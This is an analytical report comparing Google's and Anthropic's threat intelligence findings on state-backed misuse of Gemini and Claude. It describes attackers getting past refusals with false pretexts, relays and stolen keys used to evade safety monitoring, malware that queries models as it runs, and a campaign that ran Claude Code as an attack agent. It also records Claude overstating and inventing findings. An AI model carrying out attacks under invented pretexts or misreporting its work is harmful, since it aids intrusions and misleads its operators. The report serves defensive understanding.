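# Google's and Anthropic's threat intelligence reports on state-backed misuse of their AI models

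## How an AI company finds state-backed users and reports on them

Google and Anthropic each employ investigators who look for government hackers, propagandists and sanctions evaders among the users of their AI models, Gemini and Claude respectively. Since January 2025, both companies have published some of their findings. This work is a branch of threat intelligence, which identifies attackers, their methods and their infrastructure so that others can defend against them. Threat intelligence analysts often work backwards from traces that an attacker left on a victim's machines. A company that hosts a chatbot can also read what the attacker typed while preparing the attack.

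The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers across Google's services, writes Google's reports. Anthropic has a Threat Intelligence team, which works with the staff who maintain Claude's safeguards. Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to report such misuse, announcing in February 2024 that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

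Google's reports:

- January 2025: *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*
- 5 November 2025: *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*: Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools
- 12 February 2026: *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*: Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration of AI for Adversarial Use
- 11 May 2026: *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*: Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation…
- 8 September 2026: *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*: From Prompting to Autonomy – The Evolution of Adversarial AI
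- 16 November 2026: *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold

Anthropic's reports:

- March 2025, published on 23 April: *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*
- August 2025: *Threat Intelligence Report*
- November 2025: *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*
- September 2026: *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*

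In this report, a state-backed actor is a group that a company judges to be working for a government or with its support. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a government-backed hacking group, often named with a number, such as Russia's APT28 or Iran's APT42. An information operation is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to influence an online audience. Anthropic uses its own label for the actors it catches, Generative Threat Group (GTG) followed by a number. A GTG may be a spy service, a criminal gang or a lone activist.

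### From a first signal to a published report

A case begins with a signal, which may come from a classifier (an automated filter that flags harmful requests or answers) or from an internet address that another security firm has already tied to a hacking group. Investigators then review the account's activity to work out what the user is trying to do and whether anything outside the chat confirms it. In its 2026 report, Anthropic also tried to estimate uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it in speed, scale or depth.

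Attribution is the judgement of who is behind the activity. Readers mostly have to infer how confident a company is from its wording, and labelling every case "state-backed" hides the differences. In August 2025 Anthropic called a group that attacked Vietnamese infrastructure Chinese because its working methods, language and choice of targets all resembled those of Chinese advanced persistent threat (APT) groups. In September 2026 Anthropic described its attribution of one espionage group as "consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian group. In its first report, Anthropic wrote that an influence-for-hire business pushed the kind of narratives it would expect from a state campaign, but that it had not confirmed a state connection.

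AI is also making some of the clues less reliable. Investigators used to treat an operation's sophistication as a hint that a government was behind it. By September 2026 Anthropic no longer considered that reliable, because it had seen a lone hacktivist, criminals and a state espionage operator all sustain campaigns against many victims. Programming style may also become a weaker clue. Anthropic noted in August 2025 that code written with a model's help reflects the model's style, which makes the human author harder to recognise.

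The company then bans the actor. Google describes disabling the actor's "assets", such as accounts and projects, while Anthropic describes banning accounts. The model may refuse a request earlier, during a conversation, but a refusal leaves the account open. iTnews, in *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, pointed out that disabling accounts after detection gives an attacker time to get something useful. But a ban also stops investigators from watching the actor, and the order of steps varies. For the Chinese group active in Vietnam, whose campaign lasted nine months, Anthropic listed extra monitoring and a referral to the authorities but didn't mention a ban.

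Investigators then use what they learned to improve the product's safeguards. GTIG passes its findings to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, which adjusts both the classifiers and the model to refuse similar requests. After a data-extortion case in 2025, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of activity and gave partners indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that let defenders recognise an attacker. Both companies also report some cases to the authorities.

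Publishing a report is the last step, and it can come months after the activity. In TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, a Google spokesperson said the research behind the January 2025 report ran over the course of 2024. Anthropic's August 2025 report includes accounts that North Korean operators opened in October 2024. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic picked its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had seen and warned that they are not typical misuse, so they are better evidence of what people can do with Claude than of what state-backed users commonly do with it.

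### Google starts with the group

GTIG and its predecessors were tracking hacking groups long before Gemini existed, and they recognise many of them by technical signals, including the infrastructure the groups operate from. For the January 2025 study, Google compared those signals with activity on its own platforms to identify Gemini use by groups it already tracked. It then examined the groups' prompts using both analysts and language models. The study covered only the Gemini web application, not use through the API, which lets other software send requests to the model.

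This order of work lets Google form a view on who the user is before anyone reads a prompt. Google can sometimes also connect a user's prompts to attacks by the same user. One North Korean group asked Gemini about organisations it had already targeted in phishing and malware campaigns, which Google had detected and disrupted. In February 2026 Google described an unattributed actor that used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and credentials, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. Such a connection is much stronger evidence of harm than a suspicious prompt alone.

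The conversations can also supply new leads. In November 2025 Google reported that an Iranian group had mistakenly revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key in code it pasted into Gemini while seeking help with a script. Google used these details to disrupt the wider campaign.

Google's later reports draw on more than Gemini. By May 2026 Google was also using investigations by Mandiant, its subsidiary that responds to break-ins at other organisations, and CyberInsider described the same mixture for the September 2026 report. This lets Google describe AI use that did not involve its own model. In one criminal case, Google did not believe that the attackers had used Gemini, but it inferred from the code with high confidence that some AI model had helped. The code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. However, an analyst who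 has only the finished code cannot see what the attacker asked for or how much the model contributed.

### Anthropic starts with the conversation

Anthropic, founded in 2021, has no comparable archive of hacking groups, and its investigations start mostly from activity on its own platform. Its classifiers check users' requests, as well as Claude's answers before or after delivery. In its first report, Anthropic called its threat intelligence programme a "safety net" for harms that this standard detection misses, and named two other tools its investigators used.

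One is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in *Clio* (2024) to study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. In research use, a model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, describes each group, discards groups small enough to identify someone, and automatically checks for any remaining private information. An analyst can see that many people are asking for help with tax forms, for example, but not who they are.

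Finding abusers requires identifying individual accounts, so when Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum group size and the audit. A small number of authorised employees can then trace the results back to accounts. The safety findings in the Clio paper cover the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, but not developers who build on Claude through its API. When Anthropic credited Clio with finding a Russian-speaking malware developer in 2025, it still called the tool "privacy-preserving", a description that fits Clio's research use better than its use in finding accounts to ban.

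The other tool, hierarchical summarization, is meant to detect harm that is visible only across many interactions. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, developed it after Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. They give the example of a request to click a button on a website, which might be a test of the site or one of thousands of clicks in a scheme to defraud advertisers. A reviewer couldn't tell which from the request alone. The system summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can judge the pattern. The paper presents this as early research with room to improve.

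Neither tool accounts for every case. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic credited "ad hoc threat hunting", or manual searches by investigators, with finding the Chinese group that attacked Vietnam. It found North Korean IT workers through public reporting, then traced more of their accounts using intelligence shared privately by other organisations. A separate North Korean hacking group got no further than signing up, so Anthropic could only guess what it had wanted Claude for. Automated checks immediately banned two of the group's four accounts, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. The accounts used infrastructure that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported, so Anthropic had in effect caught the group using Google's method and some of its data.

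### What each method misses

Google's matching depends on prior knowledge, so a newly formed unit using clean accounts and unfamiliar servers would look like any other customer until something else connected it to a government. Anthropic's tools can find users the company didn't already know about, as Clio did with the Russian-speaking developer, but only if their conversations stand out, and a careful user can avoid that. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TechTarget that attackers have a "huge breadth of opportunity" to generate helpful code without breaking any of a model's rules.

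Both approaches work less well against actors who hide their origin. In May 2026, Google described Chinese groups experimenting with tools that register premium accounts automatically and with relay services that pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one connection. Pooling can hide an individual's pattern of use from safety monitoring. Google suggests looking for the network traces of the relays themselves. Stolen API keys are a worse problem because the activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. According to Anthropic, one hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and blended the traffic with that of the real customers.

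An AI company can't see what groups do on other companies' models, and no company sees the prompts when a group downloads a model and runs it on its own machines. This can skew comparisons between countries. In January 2025 Google found only three Russian groups using Gemini, and they used it little. Google said the reasons were unclear, but suggested that the Russians might be avoiding Western platforms for fear of monitoring, using Russian tools, hosting models locally or preferring another Western product. Later that year Google found the Russian group APT28 using malware that calls a language model while it runs. The model was an open Chinese one on a platform that Google does not own. Light use of Gemini was therefore poor evidence of light use of AI. Similarly, Iran's place as the heaviest user in the January study may partly reflect which groups chose Gemini and which ones GTIG could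 recognise.

In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, says we can now assume that every attacker uses AI "in some capacity". If he is right, the number of groups in either company's reports is a minimum, and it depends heavily on which groups were careless or already known.

### When an ordinary prompt counts as misuse

Many of the prompts in these reports would look harmless to someone who didn't know who sent them. In January 2025, Google reported that a North Korean group had asked about average salaries and jobs on LinkedIn and requested cover letters. Google granted that any job seeker might ask the same things, but treated the requests as suspect because North Korea places IT workers at Western companies under false identities and collects their wages. Chinese groups' requests resembled those of an IT administrator trying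 to save time. One group asked for help with impacket, a common programming toolkit for working with network protocols, and Google judged the purpose malicious from what it knew of the user.

Later Google reports also describe prompts that look harmless unless the reader knows who wrote them. In November 2025 Google wrote that a Chinese group's questions, which the group said were for a security competition, would have been benign from a real contestant. In February 2026 it wrote that a prompt written into a piece of malware would probably not look malicious to someone who didn't know where it came from. But Google did not treat everything a tracked group typed as an attack. Its January 2025 study described most of the limited Russian use as apparently benign.

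A filter that reads one prompt at a time cannot distinguish state-backed hackers from students and system administrators who make similar requests. A strict filter would turn away legitimate users, while a lenient one would give a competent hacking group much of what it needs. To do better, a company has to look at an account's behaviour over time and combine it with information from outside the chat, such as network addresses and past campaigns. This is more intrusive than scanning for forbidden requests, because the company must also process ordinary users' activity to pick out the suspicious accounts. It also makes some mistakes hard to notice. If GTIG wrongly matched a real job seeker to a North Korean group, nothing in the conversation would reveal the error, because analysts would expect a member of that group to request a cover letter too.

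In November 2025, iTnews asked Google how it monitors the use of Gemini. A spokesperson replied that the company follows responsible data practices designed to respect privacy, and listed technical measures including classifiers for prompt injection, the removal of suspicious links, and requests for the user's confirmation. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts on them. Most of the listed measures protect Gemini's users against such attacks. They have little to do with how Google analysts come to read someone's prompts, which was closer to what iTnews had asked.

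## What Google reported: from routine help to AI-enabled malware

### January 2025: faster attackers, no new techniques

In its January 2025 study, Google found hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini. They included over 20 Chinese groups, over 10 Iranian, nine North Korean and three Russian. The Iranian groups used Gemini most, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of their use. Eight Iranian groups also sent three quarters of the prompts that Google linked to information operations. Google did not report total prompt counts, so APT42's share could be a few hundred prompts or many thousands.

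Most of the requests were unremarkable. APT42 specialises in phishing (deceptive messages that steal passwords or deliver malware) and used Gemini to tailor text to a US defence organisation, but it spent most of its effort researching publicly known software flaws. North Korean groups researched companies in 13 countries and asked about South Korean nuclear plants, and Gemini answered with facts easily found through a web search. A Russian group asked for help rewriting publicly available malware in another programming language. Iranian propagandists asked Gemini to make translations sound native, or to rewrite text about immigration and crime in a particular tone.

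DRAGONBRIDGE, a pro-China group and the most prolific propaganda network that Google tracks, mainly used Gemini for general research. Since 2022 it had also been using another company's service to make videos with AI-generated newsreaders. Google found that the videos had not significantly increased its engagement from real viewers.

Google concluded that AI let attackers work "faster and at higher volume" but had not given them novel capabilities. It compared Gemini to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits that save a skilled hacker time. Google was looking for new kinds of attack, so a weak group that learned to do what stronger groups already do would not have counted. Google acknowledged that Gemini could help less skilled attackers build tools more quickly, but it didn't try to measure this effect.

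The conclusion is least secure for Russia, whose groups barely used Gemini and may have been using models that Google cannot see.

### November 2025: testing the "new operational phase"

Ten months later, Google announced that adversaries had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations. It called this a "new operational phase of AI abuse", with tools that change their behaviour while they run. The main evidence was a table of five malware families, each of which Google labelled as either experimental or observed in operations.

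| Family | What it does | Where AI comes in | Google's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer | Carries text meant to get it past AI security tools | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Steals documents and system information | Gets its commands from a language model | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals software developers' credentials | Uses AI tools on the victim's machine to search for more secrets | Observed in operations |
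| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself behind a decoy program | Requests new versions of its own code from Gemini | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Steals and encrypts files | Has a language model write its scripts as it runs | Experimental |

Attackers were using three malware families, FRUITSHELL, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, which gives the claim some support. But FRUITSHELL is a poor example, because its prompts target the defender's AI and Google doesn't describe it as calling a model of its own. The other two are AI-enabled, and Google tied only PROMPTSTEAL to a government.

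PROMPTSTEAL is the report's best evidence of AI-enabled malware. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. In June 2025 Google identified the Russian group APT28 using it against Ukraine, whose computer emergency team had reported the same malware under the name LAMEHUG. It is disguised as an image generator. While the victim uses the program, the malware sends prewritten requests to Qwen, an open Chinese model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. Qwen returns Windows commands. The malware runs them unchecked and sends the results to the attackers.

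The malware asked a model for commands to collect information about the computer and copy its documents. This method of theft was new, but a conventional script could do the same things. Using a model keeps the commands out of the malware file, where a scanner might recognise them, but it also makes the malware dependent on an outside service. APT28 probably reached that service with stolen access tokens. The attack did not use Gemini, so better safeguards on Gemini would not have stopped it.

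PROMPTFLUX did use Gemini, and it comes closest to Google's description of malware that changes as it runs. One version was designed to have Gemini rewrite the malware's entire code every hour to avoid antivirus software, but the developer had switched off the function that would carry out the update. Google judged that the malware could not yet compromise a device or network. Google did not attribute it to any known actor, though the file names looked like the work of criminals after money. None of the malware families in the table used Gemini in a live operation by a state-backed actor.

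Google's shorter accounts of the same findings were more cautious. In a companion post, Google wrote that adversaries were "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of Google's threat intelligence, also used the word "experimenting" in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*. "Experimenting" fits the table better than "deploying", although it understates what APT28 did in Ukraine.

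Most state-backed use of Gemini resembled what Google had reported in January. The Chinese group APT41 asked for help with code for several tools, including one for controlling compromised computers. UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, used Gemini to write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings and tried to get code for stealing cryptocurrency. A suspected Chinese actor sought help at several stages of an intrusion, including on cloud systems it did not know well. In four write-ups, Google said in almost the same words that the activity resembled its January findings, with attackers using Gemini for productivity rather than novel capabilities.

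Google reported that APT42 had tried to build an agent that would turn plain-language questions into searches of sensitive personal data. An operator could have used it to find a phone number's owner, follow someone's travel or list people who shared some attribute. Google did not establish that the tool worked. If it did work, it could have made surveillance much easier for people who can't write database queries, even though the searches themselves are not new.

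Google's claim of a "new operational phase" was about what attackers were already doing, but the report's only examples of this were one Russian tool used against Ukraine and a credential stealer with no named owner. Google explained the gap by calling the experimental malware an "early indicator" of where attacks were heading, which is a reasonable basis for a warning, and admitted that it was only starting to see such activity.

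### When Gemini refused and when it helped

The two 2025 reports also give different impressions of Gemini's safeguards. In January, Google wrote that the safeguards had restricted content that would make attackers more capable. Attackers who pasted in publicly available jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions) got refusals, and one group gave up after a single refusal. But Gemini did give a North Korean group several versions of code for recording from a webcam. It also supplied code snippets for detecting a virtual machine, a check that helps malware avoid analysis. In January, the safeguards mainly blocked more elaborate or openly malicious requests.

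In November, Google acknowledged that its AI model had refused a request from a China-linked actor, but that the actor then gave a false reason for asking and obtained information it could use to break into a system. The actor went on to use the same approach for other parts of its work. Google responded as it usually does, by tightening its safeguards.

Results since then have been mixed. In February 2026, Google reported that a Chinese group, UNC795, consulted Gemini several days a week, and that Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create capabilities that broke Google's rules. In May, Google was still describing hackers who used invented scenarios to support their research into flaws in routers and other devices.

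Using Gemini can also hurt the attacker. TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian group also known as MuddyWater, gave away its server's address and encryption key while asking for help with a script. The group was moving from publicly available tools to its own malware, which Google called an evolution in its capability. Google wrote that reliance on language models had led some attackers into "critical operational security failures". Attackers who run a model on their own machines avoid this risk, so Google is more likely to catch such mistakes among groups that use hosted models.

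### 2026: attackers hand more of the work to agents

In February 2026 Google toned down its claims, saying that it had not seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve breakthrough capabilities and that the experimental malware had brought no "revolutionary paradigm shifts". The newest malware family to call Gemini, HONESTCUE, requested code that would download and run a second piece of malware. Google did not link it to any known group, but suspected that one person or a small team with limited skills was still testing the idea.

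Yet the February report contained better evidence of harm than the November one, because Google could now connect some Gemini use to later attacks. One example was the phishing campaign described earlier. Google also reported that the Chinese group Temp.HEX had used Gemini and other AI tools to gather information on people in Pakistan, and shortly afterwards had included similar targets in a campaign. This connection is looser than in the phishing case, because Google did not see the group attack the people it had researched. Google reported that another Chinese group, APT31, had used Gemini to analyse the results of security tests against specific US targets.

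Google also looked for attackers using AI agents, systems that carry out many steps without constant human direction. In February it had no evidence of this in real operations. By May, it had found a suspected Chinese actor using agentic tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The tools chose their next steps and checked possible weaknesses with little apparent human direction. Google did not name the model the tools used.

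The May report covered several kinds of actor and model. Its most striking case, mentioned earlier, was the one in which Google recognised AI's help from the style of the code. It involved criminals rather than a government, and a model other than Gemini. The criminals had a working exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker who already had a valid username and password could use the flaw to get around the second step of a login. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, and Google thought it might have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

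State-backed actors were using AI more heavily too. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thought it would be impractical to manage so many exploits without AI, which makes this a clearer example of uplift than anything in the January 2025 study. Google did not name the model APT45 used. The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably managed a network of devices used to hide where its attacks came from.

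Google also described two malware families from suspected Russian operations against Ukraine as "AI-enabled". In both cases, a model appears to have written harmless filler to disguise the malicious code. One program checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, only to make the code look harmless. As Google describes them, neither family calls a model while running, so they are better described as malware written with AI help.

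PROMPTSPY fits the stricter definition. This Android backdoor, which the security firm ESET first identified, sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen. Gemini returns instructions for where to tap or swipe, and the malware carries them out. This is much closer than PROMPTFLUX to the adaptive malware that Google had predicted. But Google did not name the actor behind PROMPTSPY, so it adds no evidence about state-backed groups. Google disabled the actor's assets and found no apps containing the malware in its Play store.

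Propaganda changed less. In May, Google still saw no breakthrough from information operations and had not found any content they made with its tools circulating. Its most concrete example came from monitoring the open internet, where a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload had altered genuine news videos, adding what was probably an AI imitation of the journalist's voice.

By September, the leading example was again criminal. CyberInsider reported that a financially motivated actor had broken into an organisation's cloud systems, then used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft campaign in under six hours. IT Brief Australia described another intrusion in which the attacker switched on AI services in the victim's cloud account and requested more graphics hardware to run them, a way to get computing power at the victim's expense.

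### November 2026: an attack without a human in the loop

Google's November 2026 report contained its strongest claim so far. Otto (2026) wrote in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google had found a system, which it named exploit_agent, that watched for security updates to widely used software. The system compared the code before and after each update to infer the flaw, then wrote an exploit and launched it. It could combine frontier models with models the attackers ran themselves.

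In the May case, AI had helped to find a flaw and write the exploit. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the newer case was the first Google had identified in which an attacker also automated the break-in.

The phrase "without a human in the loop" needs qualifying, because a person still had to install exploit_agent and supply it with keys for the models. Its configuration file contained instructions for doing so. Google placed the threat at "Stage 5" of its own scale. According to Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, that stage means AI models carry out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. These descriptions are compatible if the human sets up the campaign and the software handles each intrusion. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University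 of Technology, gave Information Age a more careful description of a system set up to go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in" without a person steering each step.

There is little evidence of who was responsible, and Google named no group or state, as Otto noted. The code contained comments in Russian, and data on the server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The comments suggest that a Russian speaker wrote or ran the software, but that person could have worked for a criminal gang as easily as for an intelligence service. The case therefore can't be classed as state-backed, or with any confidence as criminal.

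The November findings on state-backed actors were more modest. Google cited a China-linked group that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. It also saw open-source attack frameworks used against a US aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia, though Otto's account doesn't link that activity to a government. Costello thought well-resourced state groups kept an advantage in long, targeted operations, while AI reduced smaller criminal groups' need to hire specialists.

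Some of Google's supporting numbers are also weaker evidence than they appear. Otto reported that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. That count includes all exploited zero-days, whether or not AI helped to find them. It is also weak evidence about exploit_agent, which works from flaws that already have a fix. When developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP that October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them did not work, and many were probably AI-generated.

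A campaign in August is better evidence that automation can do damage. Attackers used language models to test known flaws in PaperCut, an Australian print-management program, and to compile lists of targets. According to Information Age, the campaign hit hundreds of organisations.

Nine months after finding no "revolutionary paradigm shifts", Google described a "paradigm shift towards intrusions occurring at machine speed", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*. Yet GTIG's John Hultquist said in a company statement quoted by Mancini that the attacks used no "groundbreaking methods". They exploited unfixed problems faster and at larger scale, which is close to what Google had found in January 2025. But speed now matters more. An update reveals a flaw to attackers as soon as it comes out, but protects only the organisations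 that have installed it. If working faster lets an attacker produce a working exploit before most organisations install the update, an attack that would have failed can succeed.

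## What Anthropic reported: influence for hire, North Korean workers and espionage

### March 2025: an influence service with no confirmed state client

Google's first study covered dozens of groups that the company was already tracking. Anthropic's first report, in March 2025, covered four cases, and Anthropic attributed none of them to a state.

The main case was a business that sold political influence. It ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own persona and political views, and used Claude to write their replies in the right language. It also used Claude to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Anthropic considered this the most novel use, because Claude was directing the accounts as well as writing for them.

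The Hacker News (2025) reported that the business had run at least four campaigns. Its accounts praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, criticised European regulation, and supported political figures in Albania and Kenya. The accounts had instructions to reply with humour or sarcasm when other users accused them of being bots. Anthropic suspected state involvement but did not confirm it, and a company or political party might pay for such messages as well as a government. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of the content went viral. Engagement is a weak measure of influence, since a bot can engage with people who ignore it.

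The other three cases involved stolen passwords for security cameras, a scam aimed at job seekers in Eastern Europe, and a novice writing malware. Anthropic had not confirmed that any of these efforts succeeded outside Claude.

### August 2025: North Korea's remote workers

The North Korean IT worker scheme takes up more of Anthropic's August 2025 report than any other state-backed case. Anthropic divided the scheme into four phases. First, workers created personas, using Claude to invent career histories and portfolios and to look up cultural references. They then applied for jobs, using Claude to tailor their CVs and cover letters, prepare interview answers and help them during live coding tests. Once hired, they had to keep the job by delivering code, responding to colleagues' comments on it and taking part in team conversations. In the final revenue phase, their wages funded the North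 Korean government.

Most of the activity belonged to the third phase. Anthropic estimated that about 80% of the workers' Claude use was consistent with active employment. By type of task, the shares were:

| Task | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
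| Backend development (the code that runs on servers) | 3% |

Anthropic did not say whether it counted conversations, messages or something else, or how it recognised work for an employer. Programming makes up 90% of the total, so some of it was presumably for portfolios, hiring tests or practice.

Anthropic could see requests for code and interview answers, but not payslips or employers' opinions of the work. It relied on public reporting for the claim that workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue. It cited the FBI for the estimate that the scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year for weapons programmes. In its shorter web summary, Anthropic wrote that it had "discovered" workers using Claude to get and keep jobs at Fortune 500 companies, and left out the reference to public reporting.

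Other AI companies had seen parts of the same scheme. Besides the requests for cover letters and salary figures described earlier, Google reported in January 2025 that IT workers had accounts on AI writing tools and at a company that hires people to train AI models. It said the scheme involved thousands of workers and affected hundreds of US companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes accounts that produced CVs, online profiles and cover letters for fictitious applicants. These findings support Anthropic's account of how the workers use AI to get hired, but they don't show whether the workers can do the jobs.

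### Could the workers do the job without Claude?

Anthropic called the workers' "complete dependency" on AI its most striking finding. It wrote that they did not appear able to write code, fix bugs or communicate professionally without Claude. Elsewhere in the report it used the softer phrase "apparent dependency". The difference affects Anthropic's wider conclusion. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which probably limited how many it could send out. If untrained people can now do these jobs, that limit is gone, and Anthropic wrote in its web summary that AI had "eliminated" it.

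The published evidence consists of simulated prompts that Anthropic's team wrote to illustrate what it had seen. The users in these examples ask how to use Outlook, what a line of database configuration means and how to set up a project. Those are basic questions for someone in a well-paid engineering job. But the prompts don't show what the workers could have done unaided, since many competent programmers ask a model for code they could write themselves. A worker's Claude history also leaves out any work done without Claude. Anthropic did not compare the North Koreans with ordinary programmers who use Claude, which would have been one way to tell whether their questions were unusual.

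Workload could explain much of the workers' heavy use of Claude. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025) describes services that help workers manage messages for several personas, translate and summarise conversations, and practise interviews. Okta, which sells identity-checking software, found that workers also used AI to hold several jobs at once. According to Insurance Journal's *North Korean IT Warriors Push to Infiltrate European Firms* (2025), Google found one worker using at least 12 personas in late 2024. North Korean workers in the UK had taken on demanding projects, including advanced blockchain and AI applications. Even a skilled worker with several full-time jobs has good reason to delegate easy tasks. Anthropic thought that AI probably let each worker hold several jobs, which weakens its inference that they used Claude because they couldn't code.

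The evidence that workers struggled with English is stronger than the evidence that they couldn't program. In Anthropic's examples, users ask what a smiley means and what a colleague meant by a remark about a picnic. A fluent speaker would have no reason to ask, even when busy. If the examples match the real prompts, some workers lacked the language and cultural knowledge for an office job, and some probably lacked basic technical knowledge too. The examples don't show that the workers as a group couldn't program.

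The scheme also worked before chatbots could have helped much. In January 2025, US prosecutors indicted two North Koreans and three alleged facilitators. According to Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, the indictment described a six-year scheme to work remotely for at least 64 US companies, ten of which paid at least $866,255. The scheme must therefore have started years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Anthropic acknowledged in its summary that the fraud predates language models. This history is consistent with Anthropic's argument that untrained workers are now joining or replacing trained ones. But to show that AI removed a limit on the scheme, Anthropic would need evidence that the number of workers grew or that their training shrank, and it gave neither. Its September 2026 report contained no North Korean case that might have provided this evidence.

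### From adviser to operator

The August 2025 report also covered two state-backed hacking groups. One, a Chinese group that attacked Vietnam, used Claude for nine months to write scanning tools, improve its password cracking and analyse what it had learned about its targets. Anthropic found that the group used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into categories such as reconnaissance and credential theft. The group appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. A group could reach 12 of 14 by asking a few questions in each category, so the figure reflects how broadly the group used Claude and is weak evidence of how much Claude helped.

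The second group was North Korean and ran a campaign called Contagious Interview, offering software developers fake jobs and hiding malware in the coding tests. The group abandoned its four accounts without sending a prompt after automated checks banned two of them. Anthropic rightly presented this as a success for the checks, but the campaign continued without Claude. Outside researchers counted more than 140 victims of the campaign.

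In the Vietnamese campaign, Claude advised the hackers and wrote code for them. The same report describes a criminal who extorted at least 17 organisations and went further, using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to carry out parts of the break-ins.

In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had automated most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. It detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days working out its extent and banning accounts. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but published no indicators of compromise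 that would let outsiders check.

The hackers built a framework around Claude Code and ordinary open-source security tools. A person chose the target, and the framework divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. It gave these tasks to several instances of Claude, which searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits and tested stolen credentials. The hackers misled Claude about who they were and what the work was for. People approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

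Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of its requests. Because software that sends several requests a second will dominate any count of activity, the estimate is good evidence of automation but poor evidence of how much of the skill came from Claude. In the web summary, Anthropic applied the same figure to "the campaign" as a whole, even though people had chosen the targets and built the framework. It estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Anthropic also first wrote in the summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

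Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### September 2026: espionage with self-repairing tools

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report, used AI both to carry out attacks and to maintain its tools. Its AI agents tested whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Other automated workflows registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. According to Anthropic, the human operator intervened mainly to refine the instructions behind these workflows.

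The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in drones. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and compromised at least three suppliers of hotel wifi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had described the same hotel wifi method in July 2026, which gives that part of Anthropic's account some outside support.

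Defenders have traditionally slowed such groups by learning to recognise their tools, which the attackers then had to rebuild. Anthropic argued that automated rebuilding shifts the burden back to defenders, but it qualified this with "at least in theory" and gave no figures for how fast or how often the new versions escaped detection. The group did serious damage while relying heavily on AI, but we don't know how much less it would have stolen without AI.

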